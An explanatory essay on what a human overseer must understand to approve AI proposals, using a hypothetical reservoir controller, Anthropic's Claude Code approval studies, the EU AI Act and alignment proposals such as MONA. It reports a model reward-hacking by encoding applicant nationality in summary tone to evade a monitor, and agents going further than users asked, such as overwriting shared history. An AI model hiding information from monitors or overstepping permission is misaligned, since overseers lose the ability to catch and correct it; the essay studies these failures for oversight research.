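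Bugs in verified software tend to come from the assumptions that its proofs rely on. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating many computers and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from wrong assumptions, for instance about how the surrounding, unverified code behaved.

### A controller that never overtops

Suppose a company offers a new automatic controller for the dam. It reads dozens of sensors and moves dozens of gates, which together can release up to 720 cubic metres a second. The company supplies a proof that if the lake starts below the crest and the inflow stays below 720 cubic metres a second, the water will never pass the crest. The proof is far too long for anyone to follow, but several independent checkers accept it.

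The overseer can't say why the program always opens the gates in time, and she doesn't need to. But she can ask whether 720 is safe to assume. The forecast for the storm is 700, so the assumption leaves a margin of less than 3%. Her hydrologist put the chance of an inflow above 731 at 10%, so the chance of one above 720 must be at least that. The theorem establishes only that:

chance of overtopping ≤ chance that an assumption fails

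However many checkers accept the proof, it can't by itself assure her that the risk is below 10%.

The true risk may be much lower, because the dam doesn't automatically overtop when the inflow passes 720. The theorem simply no longer applies. What happens next depends on how full the controller keeps the lake, which the theorem leaves open. At an inflow of 770 with the gates fully open, the lake gains 50 cubic metres a second, and treating it as a box gives these results:

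| Starting level below the crest (m) | Time until the dam overtops (hours) | Result in a 48-hour storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 222 | Holds |
| 0.5 | 56 | Holds |
| 0.1 | 11 | Overtops |

A controller could keep the lake at any of these levels and still satisfy the theorem. The company might prefer the highest, since a full lake stores more water to sell.

She should also ask what "inflow" means. If it means the reading on the river gauge, and a tunnel below the gauge adds another 60, the true inflow could be 760 while the controller registers 700. A mathematician could not spot this from the formal statement, but someone who knew the valley might. She should then ask what else would satisfy the theorem, because a program that left every gate fully open all year would satisfy it, and the town would run out of water.

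So the proof changes what she has to understand. She doesn't need to understand the software, but she has to know what the theorem means and know her reservoir well enough to judge the assumptions and notice what they leave out. Her employers might reasonably split these tasks, with an expert in formal methods translating the statement into plain language and a hydrologist judging the 720 figure. The overseer would then need to check that both experts meant the same inflow.

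### What nobody can write down

This kind of approval works well when people can state exactly what must not happen and can check whether the assumptions hold. Engineers used formal proof for the safety software of the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Theorems suit questions such as whether two trains could ever collide or whether water will pass a crest.

It works less well when there are several things to protect. The theorem doesn't cover the farms, which flood once the release passes 500. Someone could add a second requirement that the controller never release more than that. But with 700 coming in, the lake would then keep rising, so in a long enough storm no controller could meet both requirements. A proof could establish that the overseer will have to choose between the town and the farms, but not which she should choose.

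The company might offer to write the choice into the specification. It could count the harm of flooding only the farms as 1, assign a number to the harm of flooding the town, and prove that the controller always picks the release with the lower expected harm. On the hydrologist's figures, the controller will choose 560 over 500 and flood the farms if the town's number is 15, but will choose 500 if it is 10. The proof would be valid either way, so it could not justify the 15 to a farmer who objected.

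Some of what matters may be impossible to specify. The company can define overtopping by the height of the water, but "treat the farmers fairly" has no such definition. If the programmers substitute something they can define, such as the value of the crops, the controller will ignore the seasonal workers asleep in the barn. Crop values are a fair proxy for harm as long as nobody is on the farmland. The medallists' complaint about mathematics is similar, since solving problems was a good proxy for understanding while people could hardly do one without the other.

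An approval can include both kinds of question. The overseer could let the controller run on its own while the inflow is well below 720 and the release below 500, where the theorem covers the main danger and the river stays within its banks. For any larger release, she could require the controller to wait for a person, who would have to decide about the farms without a theorem.

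## People asked to approve what an AI system proposes

Programmers already use software that waits for a person's permission, as the controller at the dam would. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on a user's computer to complete the tasks she gives it. In its manual mode, it shows her each command or file change it proposes and goes ahead only if she approves. Most of these actions are routine, but a few could delete a database or publish a company's secrets.

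Claude Code users approve nearly everything it proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because if 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every one closely will also approve 97. To find out which users read the commands, a researcher has to show them one they ought to refuse.

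### A planted command

Anthropic tested whether people approving an AI system's commands would refuse a dangerous one. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that it let through.

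The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They can't have known less about dangerous commands by then. Unless the least careful testers had the longest sessions, many had probably stopped reading, in which case better explanations wouldn't have helped them.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But users had chosen which mode to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

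The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some users must reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Still, they show that people who approve nearly every command don't approve everything. A user knows what she wanted from the task, so she can compare a plan with it, whereas a single command may mean little to her. An overseer might likewise do better with one question about which fields may flood than with fifty about the positions of individual gates.

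Many users avoid some or all of the approval questions. About half of those who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

The automatic reviewer makes mistakes about permission too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, Anthropic found that the reviewer missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for the action. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. That user is in a similar position to the patient who agreed to a needle while picturing a thin one.

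Anthropic's engineers don't show the reviewer Claude's explanations of its commands, because a persuasive one, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action, might lead the reviewer to allow something it should block. The reviewer performed worse when it could read Claude's messages and the results of the commands. Human overseers usually see such explanations, which can mislead them too.

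### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Lumbroso recounts in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) that Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Researchers had hoped explanations would help people spot the system's mistakes. In 2023, Chen and colleagues traced the problem to explanations that show how much each feature counted, such as those LIME gives. Explanations that offered examples, which people could reason from themselves, improved their decisions.

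Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the explanations that chatbots write. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants then gave their own answer.

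| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation or sources, they did worse than chance, because the wrong answers to these questions sound plausible. An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. This suggests people got slightly better at telling them apart, though Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between the two increases as significant. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and that difference was significant.

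Lumbroso concludes that a source readers can check, or an inconsistency they can notice, restores their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment supports this, but the improvement was modest. People still accepted 68% of the wrong answers when they had sources but no explanation, and 77% when they had both.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who did click gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer more often than not. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources a chatbot gives.

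When Kim and colleagues had a chatbot write explanations for the 12 wrong answers, three of the explanations happened to contradict themselves. In one, the chatbot wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, something else about those questions could account for part of the gap.

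A reader has to compare 213 with two thirds of 430 to notice the contradiction about Brazil, but an overseer needs more than that. Suppose a proposal says that 770 cubic metres a second will enter the lake for 48 hours, that the water is 2.0 m below the crest, and that releasing 500 cubic metres a second will therefore be enough. The lake would rise by 2.33 m, but only an overseer who knows how the rise depends on the other figures will see that they contradict the conclusion. To anyone else, the extra numbers may just make the proposal look thorough.

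### When the system is usually right

Theta was wrong half the time, which is far worse than current AI systems. Suppose instead that a system were right 95% of the time and that people responded to it exactly as they did to Theta. The share of correct final answers would be:

share correct = 0.95 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.05 × (share of wrong answers rejected)

This figure is 77% with an explanation and sources, compared with 71% with sources alone, so by this measure the explanation helps. But a person who agreed with everything would score 95%, which means the measure favours anything that makes people agree.

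An overseer is needed to catch the 5% of proposals that the system gets wrong. People given only sources rejected 32% of Theta's wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. People given an explanation as well rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. At the dam, a wrong refusal could be as bad as a wrong approval. On these figures, neither version would make a person a useful check on a system that is right 95% of the time, because she would reject far more good proposals than bad ones.

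Real overseers should do better than this. A hydrologist knows much more about reservoirs than most people know about the population of Brazil, and people would presumably overrule a system less often if they had seen it succeed. But the calculation shows why a person's approval doesn't automatically make an accurate system safer. The person has to know or be able to check something that distinguishes bad proposals from good ones.

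Having the overseer form her own view first can help. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on mistaken recommendations if they had to decide before seeing them, though they liked this less. At the dam, the overseer could work out a release herself before opening the proposal. If she got 600 and the system proposed 500, she could ask why the figures differ.

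She would also need time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists, who had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on mistakes the system was likely to make. To focus on likely mistakes, they needed to know the system's strengths and weaknesses, and they asked for more insight into how it decided.

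### Feeling sure

When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised the average confidence of Kim and colleagues' participants from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7, while the share who answered correctly fell from 22% to 17%. The share who had a further question they wanted to ask was 65% without an explanation and 28% with one. An overseer who reads a fluent explanation may therefore stop asking questions even when the system is wrong.

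Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated how well they understood zips and can openers until they had to write an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. An overseer who only has to press a button never has to explain the proposal, so her first impression goes uncorrected. If the system supplies the explanation, she has even less reason to find out whether she could explain it herself.

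A person's sense of understanding is still some evidence. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with line graphs, 59% of people who saw the correct highlighting said they understood the AI, compared with 37% of those who saw the least accurate highlighting. If a participant is equally likely to have seen either version and says she understands the AI, the chance that she saw the correct one rises from 50% to 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.37), or about 61%. That is too weak a basis for a decision such as opening a dam's gates.

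Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, hold that feeling confident, finding an explanation clear, or giving a correct answer is not enough to demonstrate understanding. They also separate whether evidence supports an explanation from whether the person understands it, since people tend to merge the two questions when an explanation is clear. For example, an overseer may follow every word of an account of the storm that no evidence supports.

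### When would the answer have been different?

Suppose a coding agent reports that it found two versions of a file and kept the newer one. Lumbroso points out that this sentence could inform the user or merely discourage further questions, and that the user can't tell which from the sentence alone. If the agent adds that the older version still used a service that no longer exists, the user can check that claim. She can also see that the agent should have kept the older version if that had been the one that worked.

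Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice an agent makes should carry the condition under which it would have gone otherwise, in a form that a third party can test. He recommends recording five things:

1. the options;
2. the recommendation, and who made it;
3. the reasons for it;
4. how confident the agent is, and why;
5. what would change the recommendation, which he calls the falsifier.

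His example is a choice about how people stay logged in to a phone app. The agent recommends short-lived digital passes that the app keeps renewing, because this suits phone apps. The main alternative is for a central server to check every request. According to the record, the agent would switch to the server if security staff insisted that a cancelled login stop working on the very next request, or if a website replaced the app.

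In the first part of the test, someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts what the agent would do if something changed. If security staff demand immediate cancellation, the reader should predict a switch. If the company adds a website but keeps the app, the record doesn't cover that case, but the reader can infer from the reasons that the question is open again. If the app's colours change, the reader should predict no other change. In the second part, the same AI model gets the original task again, once unchanged and once with the change, without seeing the record. The tester then compares what the model does with the reader's predictions.

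The second part is there because an agent could write a convincing record unrelated to how it chooses. People are poor at detecting this. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them believed its explanations described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers. Lumbroso cites other research that found a model's stated reasoning can leave out what drove its answer.

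At the reservoir, the record might say that the system recommends 500 over 600 because the lake will then rise by only 1.73 m if 700 comes in for 48 hours, and the river can carry 500 without flooding the farms. It might add that the system would recommend a larger release if the forecast passed 731. Some invented results show what a tester could learn:

| Change to the task | Reader's prediction | What the system does | What the tester learns |
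|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast inflow rises to 770 | Larger release | Recommends 600 | The stated condition works here |
| Storm lasts 60 hours | Larger release, since the lake would rise 2.16 m | Still recommends 500 | The system may be ignoring duration |
| The brief mentions that the dam's owner likes a full lake | Still 500 | Recommends 450 | The record may have left out a reason |
| The gatehouse gets a new roof | Still 500 | Still recommends 500 | Nothing unexpected |

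The third result would be alarming, because a release of 450 would raise the lake by 2.16 m and overtop the dam. An overseer who saw only the original proposal would have seen no sign of this. Lumbroso warns that a mismatch should be investigated before anyone judges it, since the model may behave erratically or the second run may lack information that the first had.

Records often can't be tested as written. In an audit of ten falsifiers that people and AI systems had written under Lumbroso's scheme, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead of a condition that would show the claim was wrong. At the dam, such a falsifier might read "If this is wrong, repairs will take a year." That may be true, but the overseer still wouldn't know what to look for.

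Lumbroso's evidence that the scheme is practical is a few episodes from his own work. In one, AI systems built a whole phone app for him in a programming language he didn't need to read, and gave reasons for each choice. He could check whether the app did what he wanted, but he could only read and question the technical reasons. In another, a written recommendation called for changing a setting, but a collaborator checked the code and found that the change had been in place since 2022. Lumbroso calls these episodes illustrations, since a skilled user might have got good results anyway. Nobody has yet run the two-part test, even on the login example, though he has more than a thousand records to try it on.

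His example of what happens without recorded reasons has better evidence behind it. Judges in Virginia received a computed risk score for some offenders and could follow or ignore the resulting recommendation of a lighter punishment without saying why. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score. Researchers could see the pattern across many cases, but they had no record of the reasons for any one decision. As Lumbroso says, the study can't show whether making judges give reasons would have narrowed the gap, and people can invent reasons afterwards.

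Passing the test shows only that a record predicts the system's choices. Suppose the flood system counts crops but not people, and its record shows this. A reader could predict every recommendation correctly, and the system would still recommend flooding the barn where the seasonal workers sleep. An overseer who can predict what the system would do under other conditions grasps something about the system, but she must also grasp what the lake would do in order to tell when the system's predictable choices are wrong.

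Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been the same whatever the content. Anthropic tested almost exactly this with a planted command. When the content changed from routine to dangerous, 910 of the 1,053 testers still approved. Some may have read the command and misjudged it, but the record doesn't distinguish their approval from a rubber stamp.

### What European law asks of an overseer

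The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and essential services. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

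The understanding Article 14 calls for is mostly of the AI system itself. The system's design must enable the overseer to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, to notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and to stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. It must also enable her to interpret individual outputs correctly, and to disregard or reverse them in any particular situation. The article does not require her to understand why each output is right, or to approve each one before it takes effect. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

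An overseer at the dam could therefore have everything Article 14 requires and still not know why the system proposes 560 today. She might know that it does badly with storms that start violently, read "560" correctly as a constant flow, and have a button that stops it. Knowing the system's weakness is valuable because it helps her decide which proposals to examine closely. Article 14 also requires the developer to make understanding possible, which is different from ensuring that she understands.

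Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, a person who must act before anything happens, from a switch, a person who can stop or change a process that would otherwise run by itself. Europe's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", seems to require a gate. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 instead requires a switch, someone with the preparation and power to step in, rather than someone whose approval is needed. In their view, a person who must click "approve" every time but does so without judgement is not an overseer under Article 14. One person can hold both roles, but they warn that someone who keeps the process moving may lose the distance she needs to criticise it.

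Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

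The list of sensitive uses covers safety components in the water supply, so it might well include a system that controls a reservoir's gates. The amended Act counts a component as having a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list. The amendment also weakened a duty that applies much more widely. Organisations that develop or use AI used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

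### Epistemic access

Sterz and colleagues go further than the law in saying what an overseer needs. They propose that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. She can make a difference to the system or its effects (causal power).
2. She knows enough about the situation she has to decide about (epistemic access).
3. She can choose an action and carry it out (self-control).
4. She wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

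Epistemic access is the condition closest to understanding. Sterz and colleagues define it as "sufficient knowledge", but they say an overseer will need to understand what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she could intervene, and what would happen if she did. To know what each intervention would lead to, she has to grasp how one thing depends on another. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but on either view, an overseer who has heard only "Release 500 or the dam overtops" lacks epistemic access.

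They add that she should know which effects are most desirable, and that this may require knowledge of social norms. At the dam, she would have to consider the farms. Knowing which effects are most desirable is also the part of epistemic access that an overseer can least easily get from an explanation of the software.

How much knowledge is enough depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues accept that an overseer may be ignorant of some things as long as she can still reduce the risk, and they deliberately leave the threshold open. This is reasonable for a definition meant to cover both factory robots and university admissions, but an employer who wants to know whether a particular person understands enough needs another test.

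The four conditions help explain Anthropic's result. The testers had a working button, and the command was clearly dangerous, so many probably could have recognised the danger. As the requests piled up, they seem to have lost the attention that Sterz and colleagues include in self-control. Tiredness and over-reliance then also damage epistemic access, because a person who doesn't look at a proposal can't know what it would do.

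Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, still link control to understanding. They say that to intervene, an overseer must be able to recognise when action is needed and carry it out. But they divide the work among several people. One person might watch individual outputs as they appear, another might look for patterns over weeks, and a third might check that the organisation is following the rules. At the dam, the overseer on duty might never notice that the system underestimates violent storms, because she sees only a few a year. An engineer who compares ten years of proposals with the gauge readings could find the error in an afternoon, but he would then have to explain it to her in a form she could use during a storm.

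Sterz and colleagues also hold that their first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. On their account, an overseer who lacks epistemic access isn't responsible, even if she signed the approval forms. An employer could therefore have a signature on every release and nobody who is responsible for any of them. Zhu and colleagues address part of this problem. They hold that not understanding doesn't necessarily excuse an organisation that had a duty to obtain the knowledge.

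People's own feelings of responsibility seem to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, compared participants who had a meaningful choice before a drone crashed with others who had none. Those without a choice felt that they had known less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. An overseer who learns that refusing never changes anything may also stop trying to find out what she is approving. Her employers could test for this in a drill by showing her a proposal she ought to refuse.

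## AI designs that depend on an overseer's approval

A drill can show whether an overseer notices a bad proposal, but it doesn't change how the AI system comes up with proposals. Some researchers have designed AI systems whose choices depend on a person's judgement from the start. The designs exist mostly on paper or in small experiments, and they assume very different things about that person. Depending on the design, she may have to rate actions, forecast their value, act in the machine's place, or settle a dispute between two machines.

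### The action a person would rate highest

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his example, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* states the same rule in terms of what the operator would think "upon reflection". In chess, Arthur would play the move that Hugh would think best after studying the board, whereas a goal-directed program would play the move most likely to win.

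Hugh's judgement therefore limits what Arthur can do. If a winning move would look bad to Hugh however long he studied it, Arthur won't play it. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes in this design to do less harm than mistakes in a system's goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owners and hide the problem. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do mediocre work, and Hugh will probably notice.

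Arthur, the AI, acts on a prediction of what Hugh, the overseer, would say, so Hugh never has to say yes. His current understanding therefore matters less than what he would understand after some thought. Suppose an overseer has heard only "Release 500 or the dam overtops" but could learn the formula for the lake's rise in an afternoon. Arthur would act on the opinion she would have after learning it, even if she never did. But nobody would have authorised the release in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, which requires an actual act by a person.

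How long the overseer is supposed to think also matters. Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care about different things, or decide that she was living in a simulation. He prefers to ask what a person would say after a few hours of thought.

Even then, rating actions well is harder than it looks. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could prevent this by giving waiting 0.999 when the bridge is sound, since a short delay is almost as good as crossing. The expected rating of waiting would then be:

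0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99901

This is higher than 0.99, so Arthur waits. Christiano notes that Hugh can more easily give sensible ratings if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. Hugh therefore needs some understanding of Arthur as well as of bridges.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Hugh might also rate a harmful action highly because he doesn't understand it, and a system that searches hard for high ratings is likely to find such actions. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer can struggle to reward the right behaviour even if she is smarter than the agent. Suppose she asks an AI system for an original story and it copies a chapter from an obscure novel. She may be the better judge of fiction and still praise the story, because she hasn't read that novel and can't search every book ever written.

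Christiano's informed oversight requires the overseer to be able to find out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. He expects her to have help from AI assistants, and perhaps from tools for inspecting the agent's internal workings.

Suppose the dam's flood system has learned from old records that storms from the west bring most of their rain on the first day. It predicts an inflow of 1,000 cubic metres a second on the first day and 400 on the second, but its proposal gives only the average of 700. The overseer needs to know the first-day figure. She doesn't need to know why western storms behave this way, which the system may not be able to explain either, but she does need to understand how the lake rises, or the figure will mean nothing to her. Informed oversight would give her the figure, but she would have to supply that understanding herself.

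Christiano objects to having the overseer refuse every action she doesn't understand, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. In one of his examples, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them. He also doubts that an overseer can sort actions into those she understands and those she doesn't, because every action has some consequences she can foresee and many she can't.

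The second point is a good one, but the rule would still be workable if it required an overseer to understand only the consequences that matter most. She can't foresee everything that a release of 560 will do, but she can understand what it will do to the dam, the town and the farms. She could be wrong, though, about which consequences matter most.

Having the agent explain itself does not solve the problem either. Christiano argues that an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which an agent seeking her approval has no incentive to give. An agent trained on vast amounts of data may also have learned patterns that no short explanation could convey.

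### Universality

Christiano later tried to define precisely, in *Towards formalizing universality*, what it means for an overseer to know everything an agent knows. He compares a question-answering system, such as a team of people with AI helpers, with simpler computations, such as the agent the team oversees. The system is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation.

It would be natural to compare what the two know, but Christiano writes that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He therefore works with beliefs and trust. To find out what the team believes, you ask it. The agent might not answer honestly, so you may use any reasonable method of working out its beliefs, such as studying its behaviour or its code. The team's beliefs "dominate" the agent's if you would still trust the team after hearing both. In a simplified form, for any quantity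 X:

your estimate of X, given that the team says x and the agent says y = x

If the team expects an inflow of 760 and the agent expects 700, you should expect 760. For this to hold, the team doesn't have to be closer to the truth every time. No team could be, because even learning a true fact makes some of a person's other estimates worse.

The definition depends on who is doing the trusting. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does. How a belief came about also matters. If one program calculates a correct answer and another gives the same answer because a programmer typed in a guess, you might trust only the first. This resembles the distinction between knowledge and a lucky true belief, although Christiano set out to avoid defining knowledge.

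So universality requires the overseer to have the agent's information, but doesn't obviously require understanding. Christiano has said that an overseer must find out which facts a model "knows", and that this is less than fully understanding what the model is doing. The test is also about whose answers you should defer to, and you can adopt an answer without seeing why it is right.

Understanding might come with it anyway. X can be the answer to a what-if question, such as how high the lake would rise if a gate stuck. A team that could answer all such questions at least as well as the flood system would do very well on Ylikoski's test of understanding. Christiano's harder examples also seem to require some grasp of the subject. In one, a program simulates a room with two people in it, atom by atom. To match what the program "believes" about those people, the overseer's team would have to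 work out how the positions of the atoms relate to what the people are doing.

But this understanding would belong to the team as a whole. An overseer who only read the team's answers might understand no more than the boy whose father told him about the faulty wiring.

### Rewarding a step for its promise

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means that they try things, receive rewards, and become more likely to repeat whatever earned them. A step usually gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so a system can discover long plans that nobody taught it. Some of these plans earn the reward in a way the designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to prevent hacks that need several steps. (The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".) The difference is in what the system learns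 to maximise at each step:

ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's forecast of how much it will help later

The forecast can use any information except what happens after the step. A system trained this way can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Google model reviewed invented loan applications in two stages. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time.

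After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never incurred the penalty. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an English teacher with identical figures, it wrote of "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. It had received the same feedback at each stage, but its summaries weren't rewarded for the decisions that followed, so hiding clues in them didn't increase its reward.

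The monitor checked only for mentions of nationality and never detected the code. MONA prevented a trick that its overseer couldn't see. However, the experiment was small and artificial, and the method doesn't stop a system from fooling the overseer in a single step, for example by flattering her.

MONA also prevents the system from learning some good steps. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA system to learn, because no overseer would have forecast its value. At the dam, suppose that the best response to a certain kind of weather is to open the gates two days early, under a clear sky. Ordinary training would reward this step when the storm arrived and the lake had room for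 it. With MONA, an overseer who saw only wasted water would give the step a low forecast, and the system would learn not to propose it, so she would never get the chance to approve or refuse it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for systems far more capable than people, because nobody could tell whether a step they didn't understand was brilliant or disastrous. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, because they thought the risks were still too small to justify it.

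How much the overseer has to understand depends on how she makes her forecasts. Under the strictest version, she rewards a step only if it would help her finish the job herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she can usually predict how useful the step will be if the system carries on from there, which is easier. They say a step then earns approval only to the extent that she can see why it helps, which is close to requiring understanding-why.

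But a person can forecast well without understanding. Christiano points out that people often expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and that this reintroduces the old risks. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem with prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. If the overseer of the loan model took her forecasts from such a market, the traders might notice the code hidden in the summaries and correctly bet that the model would score well. She would then reward the model for using the code without knowing the code existed.

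### Handing control to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that either acts cautiously or lets a person, the mentor, act instead. It doesn't ask for approval. The agent has many models of how the world might work and assigns a probability to each. It considers only the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%. It judges each option by its worst result in any of those models, and picks the option whose worst result is best.

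Here is a simplified, invented version for a single decision at the dam. Each option scores between 0 and 1, with 0 if the dam overtops and lower scores for flooding more farmland:

| Possible inflow (m³/s) | Agent's confidence | Release 500 | Release 600 | Release 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 for 48 hours | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 for 24 hours, then 400 | 30% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 850 for 48 hours | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
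| 1,000 for 48 hours | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a level of 85%, the agent considers the top two rows and releases 600. At 95% it adds the third row and releases 700. At 99% it considers all four rows, and every option has a worst result of 0, so it hands control to the mentor. It may also hand over control when it estimates that the mentor would earn much more reward than its own cautious plan guarantees.

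Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for almost any event that has never happened, such as the dam overtopping, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first.

The proof relies on an ingenious idea. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which all reward stops forever. Since the event has never happened, no evidence counts against this model any more than against the true one. A pessimistic enough agent will therefore keep considering it, and it gives a worst result of 0 to any action that would cause the event. Nobody has to tell the agent that overtopping is bad, because it avoids anything unprecedented. If w is the confidence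 it had in that model at the start, and β is the level of pessimism, then:

chance that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

If w is 1%, a β of 99.99% makes this chance at least 99%.

Under similar conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. This guarantee concerns actions the mentor might choose herself, not her approval of a plan she can't follow. The agent never shows her a plan. If it found an ingenious one that required something unprecedented, it would drop the plan rather than ask her to judge it.

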